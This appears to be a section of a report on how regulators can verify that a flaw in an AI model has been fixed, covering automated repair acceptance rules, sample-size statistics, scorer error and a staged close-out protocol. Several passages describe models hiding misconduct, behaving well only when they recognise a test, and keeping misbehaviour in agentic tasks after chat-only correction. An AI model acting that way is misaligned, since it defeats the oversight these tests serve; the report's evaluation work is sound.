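Two systems for repairing AI automatically have turned the idea of a successful fix into a rule that anyone can apply. In Liu, Jin and colleagues' *EvalRx* (2026), software looks for a pattern in a model's errors, proposes a cause and tries out repairs. It accepts a repair only if all four conditions hold:

- The proposed cause has passed a test that the system fixed in advance.
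- The repair improves the faulty behaviour on held-out cases by more than a set minimum.
- Any loss elsewhere stays below a set maximum.
- The change is no more invasive than people have approved.

If a repair fails any condition, the existing version stays in use. For the toxic-gas chatbot, a regulator could apply the two numerical conditions by requiring at least 40 more correct refusals per 100 held-out dangerous requests and allowing at most two fewer good answers per 100 ordinary chemistry questions.

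| Invented repair | Extra correct refusals per 100 | Good chemistry answers lost per 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse almost all chemistry | 58 | 35 | Rejected |
| Train on the known conversations only | 12 | 0 | Rejected |
| Train on many kinds of disguised request | 51 | 1 | Accepted |

EvalRx compares each new version with both the original model and the previous version. If it compared each version only with the previous one, five repairs in a row could each lose 1.5 good answers per 100 and pass, for a total loss of 7.5. The second repair would fail the comparison with the original, because the total loss would by then be three per 100.

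The system also counts how many cases a repair fixes and how many it breaks. In a test on reading charts, one repair raised a small model's accuracy from 49.2% to 79.7%, fixing 45 cases and breaking six. Those figures imply that the test had about 128 cases and that the model originally answered 63 correctly, so the repair broke nearly one in ten of those. That loss may be acceptable for reading charts, but it would be serious if the broken cases were requests the model had previously been right to refuse.

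A repair can work even if nobody understands why. In an audio test, EvalRx fixed 30 cases and broke eight, but none of its proposed causes passed the test, so it recorded the result as a repair with an unexplained mechanism. A regulator could usefully distinguish between explained and unexplained repairs in the same way. An unexplained repair may contain the problem well, but it is hard to predict in which situations it will stop working.

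Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe HarnessFix in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*. It repairs the software around a model, such as its tools, memory and checks, without changing the model's weights. HarnessFix accepts a change only if the change reduces the target fault on held-out tasks and keeps regressions within a limit. The researchers also tested HarnessFix without this rule.

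| Set of tasks | Original software | Repaired without the acceptance rule | Repaired with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 43.3% | 55.6% | 61.7% |
| Software bugs | 45.3% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Everyday apps | 36.7% | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| Command-line work | 17.6% | 24.5% | 26.5% |

The rule added two to six percentage points, so screening out bad changes improved the final product as well as making it safer to update. However, the evidence is limited because some of the sets were small. The command-line figures come from 34 test tasks, and only 17 tasks were used to decide which changes to accept.

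Both systems mainly correct ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer or an unfinished task. Dangerous behaviour is harder to score, and a model may have more reason to hide it than to hide difficulty reading a chart. The acceptance rule depends entirely on the held-out cases. If they all look like chat, the rule would accept the correction that left 70% of the misconduct in place in Anthropic's agentic tests.

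### Which checks would have exposed the failures

Every misleading result in these experiments came from a reasonable test. Most of the better checks were not hard to run, but some required information that normally only the provider has.

| What went wrong | Test that missed it | Check that exposed it | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct remained in agentic tasks | Chat questions | Tasks with tools and chances to misbehave | Ordinary access to the model as an agent |
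| Misconduct returned near fish or code | Standard questions | The same questions with cues from the bad data | Knowledge of the training data |
| Good behaviour partly depended on recognising a test | Covert-action scenarios | Editing remarks about tests out of the reasoning | Access to the model's reasoning |
| A few new examples reversed a learned rule | Questions about the rule | Choices in which following the rule has a cost | The updated model |
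| A repair damaged something else | Tests of the original flaw | Tests of other abilities and other failures | The versions before and after |

The second check is the hardest for an outsider, who would not think to test a general chatbot on fishing trips without knowing about the recipes. Dubiński and colleagues say that even a very broad set of tests might miss such cues, and that searching for every possible one may be impractical. A provider that has traced a flaw to particular training data should therefore give the regulator that data, or at least a description of it, along with the corrected model.

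Small models can show that a check can fail. If one model can pass every chat test and still misbehave as an agent, passing chat tests does not prove that a larger model is safe. Small models are much less useful for predicting how often a correction will fail in a commercial product. Even models from the same company can respond differently to the same training. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions framed as classroom material, while GPT-4o did so for 0.3%. In the shipping experiments, documents that changed the behaviour of larger models had no effect on a model with 4 billion weights.

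Some results come from systems close to those on sale. Anthropic found the gap between chat and agentic behaviour in its own production training environment, and OpenAI's figures on reasoning about graders come from o3. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The method can therefore work on a large model, at least for failures that the audit measures.

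Repairs may still need to be redone for each new model. The repairs HarnessFix developed for GPT-5 mini improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on research questions by 5.5 points, but repairs based on Sonnet's own errors improved them by 17.7 points.

The experiments provide the least evidence about whether corrections persist over time. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive further training, and Liu and colleagues accepted at most one repair for each model and task. Neither group followed a corrected model through months of routine updates, which a regulator would have to do before it could say how long a correction lasts. Running one held-out sycophancy test on each of GPT-4o's five major updates would have produced some of that evidence.

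## How much testing and monitoring it takes to show that a fix works

After choosing the right kind of test, a regulator still has to decide how many cases the test should include. A model that fails on one dangerous request in 50 will pass a test of 20 such requests about two times in three, so passing a short test proves little. A few weeks without incidents after a fix can mislead in the same way.

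### The limit after a clean test

Suppose a model fails a fraction p of some kind of request, and testers draw n of those requests at random. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. The testers don't know p, but they can work out how large it could be before a clean result became surprising. By convention, surprising means a chance below 5%, which puts the limit where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

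Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 300 trials, the upper limit on how often it behaves that way is about 1%. After 3,000 such trials, the limit is about 0.1%. A model exactly at the limit would still have a 1 in 20 chance of passing the test. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

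Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials without a failure. The largest of the eight AI test suites Kaur reviewed had 2,100 questions. A model that did harm once in 1,000 requests would get a perfect score 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

Even 29,956 clean trials may not be enough for a popular product. If users make ten million relevant requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 failures a day. Showing that there is no more than one failure a day would take about 30 million clean trials.

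Showing that a fix made some difference takes far fewer trials. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, gives the example of a fault that appears in 1% of runs, where an engineer needs 458 clean runs to be 99% confident that a fix helped. If a targeted test triggers the fault 30% of the time, 13 clean runs are enough. But those 13 runs show only that the test's failure rate is now below 30%. By the same formula, showing a tenfold improvement, to 3%, takes 152 clean runs.

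The failure rate before a fix is usually an estimate, so *MCPA* (2019) calculates the number of clean runs needed from the lowest rate consistent with the earlier failures. If a flaw appeared in 20 of 100 attempts, its true rate could be as low as about 13%, which raises the number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence from 14 to 23.

### Why repeated runs count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent. If testers write 300 scenarios and run each 100 times, and all 30,000 runs are clean, the rule gives a limit of 0.01%. But a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so the 100th run of a scenario adds little evidence.

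Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. Dividing 30,000 by 20.8 gives an effective sample of about 1,442. The limit is then about 0.2%, which is about 20 times the limit from the simple rule. The table shows other ways to allocate 30,000 runs at the same correlation.

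| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Effective sample | Limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 2.8 | 10,714 | 0.03% |
| 300 | 100 | 20.8 | 1,442 | 0.2% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 200.8 | 149 | 2% |

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeated runs of one scenario never count as more than 1/ρ independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between the results of those runs. If ρ is 0.2, each scenario counts as at most five independent trials, so 300 scenarios count as at most 1,500, however many times testers repeat them.

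Kaur warns that an effective sample size is only a rough guide, and recommends the beta-binomial model, in which scenarios differ in how often they fail. With the same correlation, that model gives a limit of about 0.07%. The 0.2% figure fits a less favourable pattern, in which a few scenarios fail a fifth of the time and the rest never fail. If a test of 300 scenarios finds no failures, up to 1% of scenarios could still be of the bad kind, which would make the overall failure rate as high as 0.2%. A regulator that doesn't know which pattern applies should use the higher limit.

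Measured correlations are often much higher than 0.2. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five times or failed all five times. At their median correlation of 0.74, the 300 scenarios would give a limit of about 0.75%. These figures may not apply to rare dangerous answers, because such answers may behave differently from programming mistakes and because Zhou and colleagues used a setting that makes answers less random than usual.

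A test with no failures cannot show how strongly runs of the same scenario are correlated. Testers estimate this correlation from how failures cluster. For example, 60 failures in three scenarios suggest a high correlation, while 60 failures in 60 scenarios suggest a low one. A result with no failures fits a correlation of 0 as well as a correlation of 1, so testers have to get the estimate from elsewhere, such as from tests of the version with the flaw. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three runs per scenario were enough for a usable estimate. An estimate from the flawed version can still mislead if the fix removed the scattered failures and left those concentrated in a few scenarios.

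Different scenarios can also be related, for instance when testers produce ten of them by changing a few words in a template. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the margin of error on a reading test tripled after allowing for the fact that several questions were about the same passage.

### Whether the test could have caught the flaw

A model may pass thousands of tests because none of them include the inputs that make it fail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a faulty test generator that systematically misses those inputs. Passing more tests can't rule this out, and a sceptical assessor's confidence may never rise, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

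The simplest safeguard is to run the new test on the old, flawed model. If the old model passes too, the test can't show that the fix worked. A similar check would have exposed the weakness in CareFusion's steriliser test, in which a lack of growth could have meant that too few spores were alive at the start.

The same check is needed for human attackers, who adapt each attempt to the last. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts, because the attempts depend on one another. One campaign can still be strong evidence. Suppose a team breaks flawed models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. Its failure to break a model is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable (90%) as if it is flawed (10%). If the team instead broke acceptable models 85% of the time, its failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model (15%)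 as with a flawed one (10%). The regulator therefore needs to know how often the team breaks flawed models and also have some idea of how often it breaks acceptable ones, which is harder to measure.

Testers also have to score the answers, and when there are thousands, they usually use another AI model to do it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used a scorer that recognised 77% of medical answers written to be harmful. If a scorer misses 23% of bad answers, testers need about 38,900 clean results instead of 29,956 to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers are bad.

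*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human-labelled answers to correct for a scorer's missed failures and false alarms. If a scorer flags 90% of bad answers and 2% of good ones, a model that fails 1% of the time will have 2.88% of its answers flagged. To show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, the regulator should then require a flagged share slightly below 2.88%, to allow for uncertainty about the scorer's accuracy. A repaired model may give too few bad answers to measure how often the scorer misses them, but the old version can supply them.

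A model is a poor scorer of its own test answers. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a study of visual tasks, found that a second call to GPT-6.1 caught four of the model's 23 errors, while a different model caught 14.

### Comparing the versions case by case

The regulator also has to check the correction for side effects. Suppose the old chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 ordinary chemistry questions well and the corrected one answers 880. If testers treat these as two separate samples, the loss is 2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so the loss could be due to chance.

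Because both versions answered the same questions, the testers can compare them question by question. Suppose the new version lost 30 good answers, gained 10, and scored the same on the other 960. The loss is still 2 points, but the margin of error falls to about 1.2 points, so the loss is probably real. Miller recommends this paired method whenever two models take the same test, because it removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

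Kaplan applies the method to changes in a model's general behaviour. The first step is to compare two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, where any difference is noise. The second is to calculate the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, this was about 3 points for a model that nearly always behaved well. With a set of 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a finding of "no significant change" on that set would be very weak evidence that the model had stayed the same. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

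A model's settings during a test can matter more than the number of questions. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which 75% was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its score for not seeking extra power or resources was 1.2 points lower than after training on good advice, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower. Users often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a regulator should test a correction with reasoning on and off.

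### Fresh variants and who should hold them

An average score can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in families of four related prompts. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every prompt in a family correctly across repeated tries. They therefore made at least one mistake in about one family in seven.

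Kelly and colleagues built the test from prompts that at least one model had got wrong, and most of the errors involved reading images, so the gap cannot be used as an estimate for dangerous requests. But an attacker needs only one wording that works, so a regulator should ask for the share of scenarios in which the model refused every variant, as well as the share of all requests it refused.

The variants also have to be kept out of the model's training data, where test cases can end up even by accident. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US standards agency NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot access. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain such test collections under controlled access. ExecutiveGov reports that a NIST centre is also working with the organisation OpenMined on ways to run a test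 when the developer cannot share the model and the testers cannot share the questions.

Even when an independent holder keeps the test, running it can leak the prompts to the provider if the provider logs them. The holder could keep some cases unused until the final check and write new ones for every round. If a model does much better on the old cases than on new ones of the same difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked.

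### Re-testing after updates and failed fixes

Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Running 30,000 cases after every small update would be expensive, but a short test of 300 fresh cases would almost certainly catch the full return of a flaw that once appeared in 20% of cases. The short test would have about a 74% chance of missing a flaw that appeared once in 1,000 cases. The regulator could therefore require the short test after every update, including changes to the system prompt, filters and tools, and the full test after a major retraining.

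Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If a paired comparison has a 5% chance of showing a loss that isn't real, running it after each of 12 monthly updates gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The provider should have to repeat the comparison on fresh cases before anyone reopens the file, but if a dangerous answer is confirmed, the file should be reopened at once.

Unlimited retries cause the opposite error. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 5% chance of getting through a test of 29,956 requests without a failure. If the provider makes ten trivial changes and retests after each one, the chance of passing at least once is 40%. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that restarting the count after a repair can be less cautious than keeping the failure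 on the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing. With one failure on the record, the upper limit on the failure rate after n requests is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n, so the provider would need about 47,400 requests. This is harsh on a provider that has made a real repair. A milder rule would allow a new count on fresh cases but require the number of attempts to be published.

### How long to wait without an incident

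The same reasoning applies to time. Suppose a flaw caused one incident every 60 days on average, at random moments. If nothing has changed, the chance of going T days without an incident is e^(−T/60), which falls to 5% after 180 days. If monitors detect only half of the incidents, they would detect one every 120 days on average, so it takes 360 days without a detection to reach the same 5%.

| Average time between detected incidents before the fix | Quiet days to show any improvement | Quiet days to show a tenfold improvement |
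|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 | 300 |
| 60 days | 180 | 1,800 |
| 120 days | 360 | 3,600 |

The old rate must count incidents in the same way as the new one. If "one every 60 days" meant detected incidents, and monitoring is just as good after the fix, 180 days are enough. If users now report fewer of the incidents they see, more time is needed. For a similar reason, drug-safety guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed for how long, before accepting a finding of no harm.

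The wait must be longer if the old incident rate is estimated from only a few incidents. Suppose the regulator knows of three incidents in the 180 days before the fix and none in the T days since. If the rate never changed, the chance that all three fell in the earlier period is (180 ÷ (180 + T))^3, which drops to 5% when T is about 309. Counting requests may be better than counting days, because 180 days without an incident are weaker evidence if half the users have left. If a filter is in place, days without incidents show that the containment works, but not whether the provider has corrected the model.

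These waits are too long for many close-out deadlines. In the invented schedule with close-out on day 120, a model that still caused an incident every 60 days on average would have at least a 13.5% chance of causing none before close-out. The regulator can either leave the case open for a year, which discourages a provider that has done good work, or close it provisionally.

Public health officials face a similar choice when deciding whether to declare an epidemic over. The World Health Organization's rule for Ebola is to wait 42 days after the last known patient recovers or dies. Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (2020), in *A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, found this too short and too sensitive to unreported cases. They proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient fell ill, followed by 90 days of closer surveillance.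 Aircraft certification can also proceed in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of flights by a small fleet. Those flights then provide evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

For an AI model, a held-out test could support provisional close-out, and a quiet period could support final close-out. The provider would get some credit for its work on time, and the regulator could reopen the case without proving a new violation.

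### A protocol for one flaw

In the toxic-gas chatbot example, the regulator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the model gives working instructions in response to fewer than 1 in 500 disguised requests. The results below are invented.

1. The regulator defines the flaw as giving working instructions for the gas, whatever the wording, language or tool. It records the exact version of the model and orders testers to switch the filter off.
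2. An independent laboratory writes 1,000 templates and three variants of each, including translations, spreadsheets and agent tasks. The provider sees none of the 3,000 cases.
3. The laboratory tests the old model, which fails 640 cases, so the test can find the flaw. The failures show a correlation of 0.2 between variants of a template, and the AI scorer catches 90% of the bad answers that people find.
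4. The laboratory tests the corrected model in chat and as an agent, with reasoning on and off, and finds no failures in any of the four settings. The design effect is 1.4 and the effective sample about 2,143. After allowing for the scorer's misses, the limit is about 0.16%, below the target of 0.2%. The laboratory calculates this separately for each setting, because the same cases used four times are not 12,000 independent trials.
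5. Both versions answer 1,000 ordinary chemistry questions. The new one loses 12 good answers and gains eight. The net loss is 0.4 points and could plausibly be as high as 1.3, which is within the two points the regulator allows.
6. Two attack teams that have broken the old version work separately on the new one for a week each. Both fail, and the regulator counts this as two trials.
7. On day 120 the regulator closes the case provisionally and publishes the number of attempts, the settings and the limits. The filter stays on, but the provider runs the requests it blocks through the corrected model in isolation, to see whether it would have answered.
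8. Before the filter, the flaw caused an incident about every 60 days. The laboratory plants 40 test conversations and the provider's monitors catch 20, so the quiet period is 360 days. After each update, the laboratory runs 300 fresh cases. A confirmed failure reopens the original case with its original deadline.
9. On day 480, if there has been no failure, the laboratory repeats the full test with new cases on the version then in use, and the regulator closes the case.

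The weakest part is the correlation in step 4, because the laboratory measured it on the old model. If every remaining failure affected all three variants of a template, the effective sample would be only 1,000 and the limit about 0.33%, above the target. A cautious regulator would ask for about 1,700 templates instead of 1,000, so that the limit would meet the target even in that case.

### What no sample can show

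Kaur gives a short proof that a clean sample limits the failure rate only for requests like those in it. If all the failures involve requests that the test almost never includes but users often make, a test of any size can come out clean while the model fails often in use. If the laboratory wrote no cases in Swahili, its 3,000 clean results place no limit on the failure rate in Swahili, unless there is another reason to think that the model treats the languages alike. Clean results also place no limit on the failure rate in use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

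Deliberate misuse is a further problem because attackers do not choose requests at random. Suppose only one request in a billion gets the model to give the instructions. At ten million relevant requests a day, users would make such a request by chance about once every 100 days. But if an attacker finds wording that works and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same afternoon, and failure rates measured in earlier samples no longer apply.
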